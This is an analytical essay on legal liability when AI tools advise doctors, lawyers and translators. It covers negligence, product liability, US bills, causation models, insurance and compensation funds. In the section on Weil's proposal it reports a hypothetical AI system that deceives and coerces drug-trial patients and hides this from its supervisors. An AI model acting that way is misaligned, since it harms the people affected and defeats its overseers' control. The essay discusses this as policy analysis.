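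Negligent misrepresentation matters more for lawyers' and translators' clients, who usually lose only money, because it can cover such losses and product liability generally can't. But the client must belong to the limited group that the developer meant to guide, which may be hard to show when a general-purpose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. The client may also have relied only on the lawyer and never seen the chatbot's answer. The lawyer has a more natural claim against the developer, though the terms of service will probably limit it.

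Both approaches also require proof that better information would have made a difference. If the lawyers in *Mata* would have ignored a warning to check the citations, hiding the uncertainty did not cause the false filing. Some American states presume that users would have followed an adequate warning, which helps the claimant, but the defendant can rebut this presumption. In *Centocor*, the doctors' existing knowledge was enough to defeat the claim.

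The framework therefore contributes most in cases involving AI agents, where a user approves a goal and the software takes dozens of steps to reach it. When a radiologist reads one result or a lawyer pastes in one paragraph, the framework mostly gives new names to questions that product liability and malpractice law already cover.

### The employer's liability

The patient will often sue the hospital, because it is easier to identify than the developer and more likely than an individual doctor to be able to pay in full. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Freshfields confirm that this rule covers employees' use of AI, though it does not make the hospital liable for the tool itself.

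A ban on AI may not protect the employer from liability. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival bus and overturned it. The company had told him in writing not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was doing his job, however badly. A law firm whose employee breaks its rules by drafting a client's filing with a public chatbot is likely to be liable for the same reason.

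The employer can avoid vicarious liability if the professional is truly an independent contractor. Many American radiologists work for companies separate from the hospital, but some courts still hold the hospital liable when it led the patient to believe the doctor was its employee. Translation agencies often use freelancers, but a client who bought the translation from the agency may still have a contract claim against it. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by requiring radiologists to read scans faster than they safely can.

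In England, a hospital that owes a patient a non-delegable duty may be liable for a contractor's negligence, because it remains responsible for whether the contractor takes reasonable care. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered serious brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractors' negligence. The duty arises when a vulnerable person, such as a pupil or patient, is in the defendant's care and has no control over who does the work. The defendant is liable only if the contractor was negligent in performing the function that the defendant delegated.

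A non-delegable duty underlies the UK Legal Statement's example of a National Health Service hospital that may be liable for a fault in an AI tool it bought. Mishcon de Reya highlight non-delegable duties as a topic that the final version covers more fully than the draft. Relying on the hospital's duty could spare the scan patient the difficulty of showing that a developer she has never dealt with owed her one.

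The patient would still have to prove that somebody was negligent, and that the hospital had delegated part of her care rather than bought equipment. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), the House of Lords held that an employer was not liable when a worker lost an eye to a metal tool with a hidden defect, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament later reversed that result for employees, but not for patients. A hospital could argue that scan-reading software is also a tool. Its argument is weakest if the software clears some scans without any radiologist looking at them, since the software is then doing work that the hospital undertook to do.

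### Contribution claims and indemnity clauses

A hospital that pays the patient can try to recover some of the money from the developer. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets one person who is liable for damage claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. The court sets a fair contribution based on each party's responsibility. Most American states have similar rules, though they differ on how to calculate the shares and what happens after a settlement.

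To recover a contribution from the developer, the hospital must show that the developer would have been liable to the patient. It must therefore prove, as she would have had to, that the tool influenced the radiologist, and it may already have made this harder to prove. If the radiologist testified in the patient's case to having read the scan independently, the developer will quote that testimony. The hospital would now prefer the radiologist to have said that the tool's "normal" result decided how they read the scan. Its lawyers need to consider both claims before taking the radiologist's first statement.

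Contracts may settle in advance who bears liability. According to the UK Legal Statement, as quoted by Freshfields, contract is expected to be the "primary basis" for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. Through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's loss, a developer might agree to cover claims caused by a defect in its tool, or require the hospital to cover all claims arising from clinical use. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says such agreements can make a patient's lawsuit harder, because the companies may blame one another while having already reallocated the liability by contract.

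An indemnity between a hospital and a developer does not bind the patient, who can still sue whoever injured her. English law bars a business from using contract terms to exclude its liability for negligently causing death or personal injury. But in *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the Court of Appeal allowed an equipment owner to pass such liability on to its customer, because the widow of the man killed still got her compensation. A hospital that agrees to cover the developer's liability should therefore expect to pay.

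Contracts also commonly cap the developer's liability. If the tool costs £50,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, the hospital might recover only £50,000 from the developer, even if the developer's fair share is £400,000. An indemnity is also worth nothing if the developer has neither money nor insurance when the claim arrives.

In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson says that health care providers are the liable party in most US states. But Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and he thinks this may be a sign that developers will accept some of the liability.

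### Three legislative approaches

Under California's AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, no one who developed, modified or used an AI system can escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously, as Yao explains. The law applies equally to a developer, a hospital and a radiologist. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

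The argument for AB 316 is that someone should answer for a system that people built and chose to use, especially as AI agents begin to act without supervision. Critics can reply that it changes little, because an AI system can't be sued and blaming it was never a promising defence. A developer can still blame the radiologist, and the law doesn't help a patient who can't prove that the tool influenced the report.

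The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would protect developers instead. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional" uses its AI product in serving a client. To qualify, the developer must meet all of these conditions:

- Before deployment, it publishes a model card covering matters such as training data, test results, intended uses and limitations, and keeps it available.
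- It also publishes the model specification, which includes the system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It can remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing.
- It gives professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of known limitations, ways the product fails and suitable uses.
- It has not acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct.

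The developer must also update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for any later injury that the missing update proximately causes. A patient would therefore also have to prove that the missing update caused her harm. If the developer learned in March that its tool missed bleeds near the base of the skull and published nothing until June, she would need to show that a notice in April would have changed how the hospital or radiologist handled her scan in May.

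A learned professional must have a licence or similar official authorisation, be bound by professional standards and exercise independent judgment. Doctors and lawyers clearly qualify. Most American translators need no licence, so a developer would often have no immunity when a translator's client sues. The immunity would block claims under state law, except those based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would therefore block a claim over a negligently built scan reader, but a claim like Alicia Sampson's over advertising might survive.

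*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) gives the sponsor's case for the bill. Under it, professionals would remain responsible for their advice, and developers would get predictable rules in return for telling professionals what their tools can and cannot do. The documents developers publish about these limits could also help patients, since a radiologist or hospital that ignored a listed weakness would look careless.

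The main objection is that disclosure doesn't make every error detectable. A model card might state accurately that the tool misses 2 bleeds in 100, but a radiologist looking at a "normal" result can't tell whether it is one of the misses. If the radiologist was careful, the malpractice claim fails, and the immunity would remove the patient's claim against the developer as well. The bill also protects a merely negligent developer, even one that could have fixed a known fault cheaply but disclosed it instead. That seems too generous for a specialised tool, though it is easier to defend for a general chatbot whose developer never offered it for medical use.

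The RISE Act is not law. Senator Lummis introduced it on 12 June 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. It would have taken effect on 1 December 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, wants nearly the opposite. According to Bettelheim, in November 2026 it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the doctor to use the product. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

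The case for this policy is strongest when the doctor had no real choice, as when a hospital requires a triage tool that works from incomplete test results the doctor can't see. Tanner reports the AMA's view that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. An earlier AMA framework took a similar approach. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnity clauses.

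However, a doctor who reasonably relies on a suitable tool has usually not breached the standard of care. A new liability shield would matter most to doctors who followed the product's instructions but were otherwise careless, and patients should be able to sue those doctors. The protection would depend on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require a full reading of the images, a radiologist who glances at them for four seconds gets no protection. The patient would also need a workable claim against the developer to replace the one she loses, and would have to prove either a defect or negligence. Compulsory insurance would help her collect damages but not prove causation.

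Each proposal protects the group that supports it, so neither settles who should pay. If Congress adopted both the RISE Act and the AMA's shield, a patient could find both the developer and the doctor immune. She could then recover only from a hospital or another company that had required the doctor to use the tool, or had been at fault itself. (The incentives these rules create for developers are a separate question.)

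### How the rules would divide a $1 million loss

Suppose the scan patient suffers a $1 million loss and proves that the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all negligently caused it. The jury puts 40% of the fault on the radiologist, 20% on the hospital and 40% on the developer. The radiologist is an independent contractor who can pay only $250,000. No indemnity applies, and the developer has met every condition of the RISE Act.

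Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from any defendant, who can then seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. England generally uses joint and several liability for harm that a court can't divide. The rule varies among American states. California, for example, uses joint and several liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but several liability for pain and suffering.

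| Rule | Radiologist pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $250,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Several liability | $250,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| RISE immunity with joint liability | $250,000 | $750,000 | $0 | $0 |
| RISE immunity with several liability, counting the developer's fault | $250,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $550,000 |
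| RISE immunity with several liability, ignoring the developer's fault | $250,000 | $333,000 | $0 | $417,000 |

The first row applies if the patient collects from the hospital and the hospital recovers $400,000 from the developer and $250,000 from the radiologist. The hospital bears the radiologist's $150,000 shortfall, although some states would divide it between the hospital and the developer. Under several liability, the patient bears the shortfall.

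Under RISE immunity, the developer does not pay its $400,000 share. With joint liability, the hospital ends up paying that share, because the bill would probably also bar it from seeking contribution from the developer. With several liability, the patient loses the developer's 40% if the jury may still assign fault to an immune company. Otherwise, the jury divides the whole loss between the radiologist and the hospital in the same two-to-one ratio, but the radiologist still can't pay more than $250,000. The RISE Act does not say which of these two methods courts should use, and the choice changes this patient's recovery by about $133,000.

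If the hospital employed the radiologist, it would be vicariously liable for the radiologist's 40%. The patient would then recover the full $1 million under ordinary several liability. With RISE immunity, she would get $600,000 if the jury counted the developer's fault, and $1 million if it did not.

An indemnity clause can shift the same cost from the developer to the hospital without new legislation. If the hospital had agreed to cover the developer's liability, joint liability would leave the hospital paying $750,000 and the developer nothing, as under the RISE Act. Under several liability, the patient would still collect the developer's $400,000 and the hospital would reimburse the developer, whereas statutory immunity could leave the patient to bear that loss.

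## Judging whether liability leads developers to build safer AI

A developer that expects to pay for injuries caused by its scan tool has a reason to spend money preventing them, an effect economists call deterrence. Without liability, the patient suffers the harm from a missed bleed, while the developer would have to pay for any improvement that would have caught it, so the developer may not make even a cheap one.

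Supporters of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, argue that liability would lead developers to build safer AI. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, this would give companies an incentive to design their systems "with safety as a priority".

For AI that advises professionals, liability could encourage developers to build models that:

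- state uncertainty accurately, so that about 90% of the scans a tool calls "90% likely to be normal" really are normal;
- cite sources that a lawyer or doctor can open and check;
- decline tasks they do badly, such as reading images from an unfamiliar type of scanner.

Commercial pressure does not always favour models that admit uncertainty. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that language models guess partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A developer that had to pay damages for wrong guesses would have a reason to discourage them in training.

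However, liability makes developers pay for wrong answers but not for withholding useful ones. A tool that labelled half of all scans "uncertain" might seldom be blamed for a missed bleed, but radiologists would soon ignore the label. Citations can also make errors more likely if nobody reads them carefully. The physicians in Chanda's study gave up correct answers more often when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one.

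### How weak proof shrinks the incentive

Suppose, with invented figures, that a scan tool causes 50 brain injuries a year, each costing the patient $1 million. Better training data would cost the developer $20 million a year and prevent half of the injuries, saving patients $25 million. A developer that paid for all the harm would buy the data, because the data would save the developer $25 million in damages.

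If only one victim in five can prove that the tool affected the radiologist, the developer pays $10 million a year instead of $50 million. The better data would then save the developer only $5 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the data. The result is the same in negligence, even if a court would find the developer careless for not buying the data. The developer would owe damages for the 25 avoidable injuries, but only five of those patients could prove their claims.

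One in five may be too high, because many injured people never claim at all. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by medical negligence filed a malpractice claim. Product liability claims have also been rare in Europe. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 547 litigated cases across 25 EU countries from 2000 to 2016, or just over one per country per year, though this would not include cases that settled early. Wei and colleagues expect patients to sue the doctor or hospital when a claim against the manufacturer looks too difficult.

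Difficulty proving causation can also lead developers to fix the wrong errors. Suppose that victims can prove causation for 90% of the harm from invented citations, which are easy to trace, but for only 20% of the harm from missed bleeds. A developer that makes both kinds of software would pay 90 cents for each dollar of harm from invented citations and 20 cents for each dollar from missed bleeds. It would spend too little on preventing missed bleeds, even if they did far more damage.

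One remedy, proposed by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell in 1998, is for courts to multiply the damages in successful claims to make up for the cases in which the injurer escapes liability. If one victim in five succeeds, each winner would receive $5 million for a $1 million injury, and the developer would pay a total equal to the harm it caused. But four in five victims would still get nothing, and a court would have to estimate how many people had failed to prove their claims.

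### Shavell's analysis of uncertain causation

*Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1985) uses a theoretical model to study cases where nobody can tell which injuries a defendant caused. It compares an all-or-nothing rule with proportional liability, under which a defendant pays damages multiplied by the probability that it caused the harm.

In this example, 100 patients each have a missed bleed and injuries worth $1 million. The chance that the tool caused any one miss is 40% in the first column of figures and 60% in the second.

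| | 40% probability | 60% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the tool caused, on average | $40 million | $60 million |
| Damages under an all-or-nothing rule | $0 | $100 million |
| Damages under proportional liability | $40 million | $60 million |

If 100 patients are injured and each injury has a 40% chance of having been caused by the AI's error, no patient meets the "more likely than not" test and the developer pays nothing. If the chance is 60%, every patient meets the test, and the developer pays for all 100 injuries, including an expected 40 it did not cause. Under proportional liability, the developer's payments match the harm it is expected to have caused in both cases.

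The all-or-nothing rule also distorts developers' incentives near the 50% line. Suppose that radiologists would have missed 60 of the bleeds anyway. If the tool causes 59 more misses, the probability of causation is 59/119, or 49.6%, and the developer owes nothing. If it causes 61, the probability is 61/121, or 50.4%, and the developer owes $121 million. The rule gives developers no reason to improve a tool that is well below the line, and might lead them to spend far too much to bring a tool back under it.

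The usual rule works better when the evidence varies from case to case. If the developer faced both groups in the table, it would pay $100 million for $100 million of harm, because the overpayments and underpayments cancel out. Shavell is concerned about defendants whose probability of causation is consistently above or consistently below the threshold. The developer of a scan tool could easily be one of them, since the experiments on automation bias that used "no AI" as the comparison gave probabilities of around 30%.

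The choice of comparison would still matter under proportional liability, but less than under the all-or-nothing rule, where it can decide whether the patient gets all of her damages or none. Based on the estimates from Chanda's study, proportional liability would give her 28% of her damages if the comparison is with no AI, and about 74% if it is with correct AI advice.

Stremitzer and Tabbach point out that the match with expected harm also depends on the assumption that carelessness never prevents harm, which resembles the earlier assumption that wrong advice never saves a radiologist from an error. They show that, under this assumption, an ordinary causation requirement can produce the same incentives as proportional liability, but they doubt that courts decide cases the way this result requires.

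Courts already award partial damages in some cases. Pelled notes in *All-or-Nothing, or Something* that several doctrines discount the remedy by the probability that the facts support the claimant. Loss of chance is a similar idea. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been injured by DES, a drug their mothers took in pregnancy, but could not identify which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers according to market share. The scan patient has a different problem, since she knows who made the tool but not whether it affected the outcome.

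Cost is the main practical objection to proportional liability. If a patient had a $1 million injury and a 10% probability that the tool caused it, the claim would be worth $100,000, and the medical and software experts might cost more than that. The rule would be much cheaper to apply if a court settled the probability once for hundreds of claims over the same tool.

### Weil's case for stronger liability

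In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main way to control AI risk. He was replying to three researchers who thought it should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil argues that AI companies create risks for other people, and that the standard economic remedy is to make the companies bear the cost. A tax does this well for carbon dioxide, because the damage from each tonne is fairly easy to estimate but hard to trace to particular victims. He expects AI risks to be hard to estimate in advance, but the resulting harms to be easier to trace.

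Weil would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish or deter, normally only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the 100 patients would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

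Those punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Weil acknowledges that courts resist high multiples. He also accepts that the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen is very hard to estimate, but replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, before any system has failed.

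This proposal would help the scan patient less than the people in the drug trial. A missed bleed rarely indicates a risk of catastrophe, so she would get little or nothing in punitive damages. Even under strict liability, she would have to prove that the tool influenced the radiologist. Weil's expectation that AI harms will be traceable is least convincing when a professional makes the final decision.

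The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill based on a similar view of proof. The institute says victims cannot be expected to show negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. But the bill's strict liability rule would apply only to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so it would not cover an individual missed diagnosis.

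### Insolvency, delay and lost innovation

A company cannot pay more than it has. If a start-up with $20 million in assets risks causing $200 million of harm, it will treat the worst outcome as a $20 million loss. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with requirements that grow as models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy its system. Weil also suggests paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. His proposal still included insurance when Harvard (2026) advertised his talk on it.

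Courts are also slow. The US Supreme Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* nine years after the patient's injury, and a developer can replace an AI model many times in that time. LawAI, a research organisation that studies law and AI, warned Congress in a statement that courts may respond slowly because they can decide only the cases before them. Weil agrees and wants legislatures to announce the rules in advance. In his view, developers respond to the liability they expect, so the law can influence them before anyone wins a case.

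Liability could also discourage useful products. Weil replies that strict liability should deter only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise projects with wide public benefits. This seems a good answer for a scan tool that hospitals pay for because it saves lives. It is weaker for a free chatbot, because the developer may collect little of the value it provides to users and governments may not set the right subsidy. Weil adds that a negligence rule rewards developers for adopting established precautions, while strict liability also rewards them for discovering new ones.

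Weil's punitive damages are meant for harms too large for any company to compensate, but courts can award them only if a smaller accident happens first. In a post for LawAI, he admits that the approach works poorly if such smaller accidents are unlikely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of large ones. He would therefore give extra weight to small harms whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. In professional work, developers might similarly concentrate on preventing the errors that patients and clients can trace.

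### Ways to reduce liability without reducing harm

Making a model safer may cost millions of dollars, but a developer can add a disclaimer for almost nothing. If a court holds the professional responsible because the disclaimer said "verify all outputs", the developer has reduced its liability even if nobody verifies anything. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers also use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. The AI LEAD Act has a separate part on "unconscionable liability limitations" that targets unfair terms of this kind.

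In 2025, Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that about 1% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer, down from about 26% in 2022. Developers have not responded to the risk of liability by adding more warnings to answers. Warnings annoy users, and a developer can put the same words in its terms of service.

Human review can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer's instructions require a radiologist to confirm every result, but the hospital's schedule allows four seconds per scan. The radiologist would catch few errors and take the blame for the rest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A hospital could test its reviews by adding known errors to a set of practice cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

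Developers also decide what their software records. In the earlier example, the tool causes $50 million of harm and one victim in five can prove it, so the developer pays $10 million. If the software recorded less and only one victim in 20 could prove it, the developer would pay $2.5 million for the same harm. Rules that hold missing records against the company, such as those in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, reduce the advantage of recording less.

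### Wei's model of opaque and explainable tools

Wei and colleagues use game theory to study how liability affects a doctor's willingness to disagree with AI. They compare an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its conclusion as another doctor would. The payoffs are hypothetical, and the researchers did not test the model on real doctors.

With the Oracle, let p be the probability that the AI is right and L the cost of full liability. A doctor who disagrees with a correct AI bears the whole cost, L. A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI bears only part of it, because the AI's support makes the decision look reasonable and the manufacturer may share the blame. If that part is a fraction s of L:

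- expected cost of agreeing = (1 − p) × s × L;
- expected cost of disagreeing = p × L.

Agreeing with the tool carries less expected liability whenever p, the probability that the tool is right, is greater than s/(1 + s). If the doctor would bear a quarter of the liability for agreeing with a wrong answer (s = 0.25), the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A doctor who cared only about liability would therefore follow a tool that was usually wrong. Wei and colleagues expect regulators to keep such poor tools off the market, but the same arithmetic could apply to a single case. A doctor who thinks the tool is only 30% likely to be right about a particular patient would still face less expected liability by agreeing with it.

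With the AI Colleague, the doctor is fully liable for accepting a wrong answer, because the explanation should have revealed the mistake. The model gives the doctor a diligence score, k, and the system an explainability score, E, both between 0 and 1. It assumes that the chance of catching an AI error is k × p × E, and that the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct answer is (1 − k) × (1 − p × E). Independent checking then reduces the doctor's liability only if:

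k > (1 − pE) / ((1 − p)E + 1 − pE)

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that is right 70% of the time. The second row below applies their formula to one that is right 98% of the time.

| AI accuracy | Diligence needed at E = 0.5 | At E = 0.9 | At E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 58% | 50% |
| 98% | 98% | 87% | 50% |

They conclude that better explanations make it worthwhile for more doctors to think for themselves. The second row suggests that this depends heavily on the explanations being perfect. If a very accurate tool's explanations are merely good, most doctors would still reduce their liability by always agreeing with it. The model also assumes that doctors catch errors more easily when the tool is more accurate, but the opposite may be true, because people check a reliable tool less and its remaining errors may be harder to see.

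Wei and colleagues say that once a tool is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to the manufacturer than further accuracy, because it shifts responsibility to the doctor. They would hold the manufacturer liable if an explanation misrepresented how the system reached its answer, and they want regulators to consider explainability when certifying tools. But an explanation can shift responsibility without preventing mistakes. In Jabbour's experiment, visual explanations did not stop clinicians from following a biased model. Regulators should therefore ask developers to show that their explanations help doctors catch errors.

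### Physicians who would avoid leaving a record

Fear of liability can also change how doctors use a tool. *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 US physicians, from first-year residents to experienced clinicians. Each imagined being the doctor in charge of a patient at a large hospital and thought aloud while looking at a mock-up of an AI tool that recommended drugs and doses. The researchers revised the mock-up after the first nine interviews.

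The physicians have to confirm that they have read any serious drug warning their record systems display, and the confirmation becomes part of the medical record. They worried that a court might treat opening an AI recommendation as the same kind of confirmation, and this uncertainty would lead them to avoid using the tool.

The physicians had similar worries about the tool's feedback buttons. One wanted to correct its advice for patients with several illnesses but feared that ticking the box might become evidence after a bad outcome. Another would enter only text already in the medical notes, because "it's my license that's on the line". A third would email the medical director about a fault, to avoid seeming responsible for finding every error in the system.

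If many doctors did this, developers would hear about fewer mistakes, and liability would make the product harder to improve. The interviews can't show how common the problem is, because Mansi and colleagues recruited participants through online messages, their own networks and referrals. The physicians also described what they would do with a mock-up, which may differ from what they do at work.

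Some of the physicians' requests would make the tool safer and easier to defend in court. They wanted each recommendation to appear beside professional guidelines, published research and the hospital's own policy, with contact details for a specialist who could give a second opinion. Protecting AI feedback from use in most lawsuits could also help by encouraging reporting, provided the ordinary interaction log stayed available to patients. US federal law has given similar protection since 2005 to certain safety reports that hospitals and doctors make to patient safety organisations.

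### What insurers can do

Insurers can turn the possibility of a lawsuit into an annual premium. Some malpractice insurers now ask applicants which AI tools they use, whether they have a written policy, who checks the output and whether staff put confidential information into public chatbots. If a law firm wrongly tells its insurer that a lawyer checks every citation, the insurer may later refuse to pay, and the client may be unable to collect a judgment from the firm.

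Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions matter more to companies than to individual doctors, who normally have separate malpractice cover. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including the errors-and-omissions insurance that professionals buy. An exclusion may discourage a firm from using AI, but it leaves victims dependent on what the firm itself can pay.

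Insurance for AI performance could have a more direct effect on design. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer has to test the model to price such a policy, which gives the developer a financial reason to keep the model accurate.

Ordinary liability insurance can't solve the problem of weak proof, however. Insurers charge for the damages they expect to pay, so if only one victim in five can recover damages, the premium reflects only a fifth of the harm. American malpractice premiums also depend mainly on a doctor's specialty and location, and careful doctors often pay about the same as careless ones.

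Insurers have an advantage over individual patients because they see many claims. An insurer that covers hundreds of radiologists might notice that a dozen missed bleeds involved the same AI tool, then warn its customers or seek a contribution from the developer. Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began studying closed malpractice claims together, and reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. Monitoring became standard, and both injuries and premiums fell, although safer drugs and better training probably also helped.

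### Alternatives that need less proof from each victim

A no-fault fund compensates injured people without requiring them to prove who was careless. New Zealand has run a general scheme since 1974. It covers injuries caused by medical treatment, including some failures to diagnose or treat in time. In exchange, people generally give up the right to sue for compensation. The scan patient would still have to show that the missed bleed injured her, but not whether the tool or the radiologist was responsible.

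A compensation fund gives developers no incentive to improve safety if they all pay the same. The US vaccine injury fund collects 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, whatever the manufacturer's safety record, and New Zealand does not charge hospitals according to the injuries they cause. An AI fund could charge developers according to their tools' errors, without requiring patients to prove what their radiologists were thinking. Suppose two tools each read a million scans a year, including 10,000 with bleeds, and one misses 400 of the bleeds (4%) while the other misses 200 (2%). If the fund charged $50,000 per miss, the developers would pay $20 million and $10 million, so halving the error rate would save $10 million a year.

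This resembles the kind of tax that Weil thinks would be hard to apply to advanced AI, because nobody can measure the risks well enough. But independent auditors can measure a scan tool's miss rate. They would have to choose the scans themselves, since developers would prefer easy ones. It would be much harder to set a fair charge for a chatbot that people use for thousands of tasks.

Mandatory incident reporting requires weaker evidence of causation than liability does. The FDA requires manufacturers to report a death or serious injury when a device "may have caused or contributed to" it, a much lower standard than "more likely than not". The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that one purpose is to reduce the gap between what these companies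 know and what governments know. Reports can also help later patients, because if the developer of the scan tool had reported ten missed bleeds near the base of the skull, it could hardly deny knowing about the weakness. But a hospital may never realise that software contributed to a missed diagnosis, and a count of incidents doesn't show how often the tool fails unless the number of scans is also known.

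Testing before release avoids the need to prove causation in individual cases, because regulators can set a limit on the error rate across a large group. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), would keep advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria set through a programme at the Department of Energy. The tests would include outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail.

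A medical tool with a low error rate can still be dangerous if its mistakes are very persuasive, so testing the software alone would miss part of the problem. Regulators could require developers to give radiologists a set of scans that includes the tool's own wrong results and measure how often those results mislead radiologists. Weil objects that fixed rules reward companies for meeting a known standard, not for finding better methods. That is a good reason to keep liability alongside testing, but liability does not help a patient who can't prove her claim.

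### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act draft combines several of these approaches for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. The sponsors, Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released the outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed.

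Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. The one they consider strongest would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that were unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, but independent organisations would do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but without binding federal safety standards.

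The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision fits an AI agent that deletes a stranger's files much better than a tool that gives a radiologist a wrong result, because a court might not regard advice as an action against the patient. The patient would presumably still need to prove that the advice affected the radiologist's report. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, especially over harm from AI agents.

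The draft's testing rules and penalties have an advantage over liability alone because they would apply whether or not a patient could prove a case. But a specialised scan tool is probably not a frontier model, so the rules would affect it only indirectly, for example if it were built on one. Hashim and colleagues' main criticism is that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

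### Evidence that liability changes design

Nobody appears to have measured whether the threat of liability makes AI systems safer. Shavell's and Wei's results come from theoretical models, and Weil's proposal is an argument about what the law should be.

A few changes to chatbots closely followed lawsuits. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and within about a week the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. Character.AI, which also faced lawsuits over harm to young users, said in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Neither company had lost at trial, which supports Weil's view that expected liability matters more than actual awards. But journalists, parents and regulators were also putting pressure on both companies, so the timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the changes.

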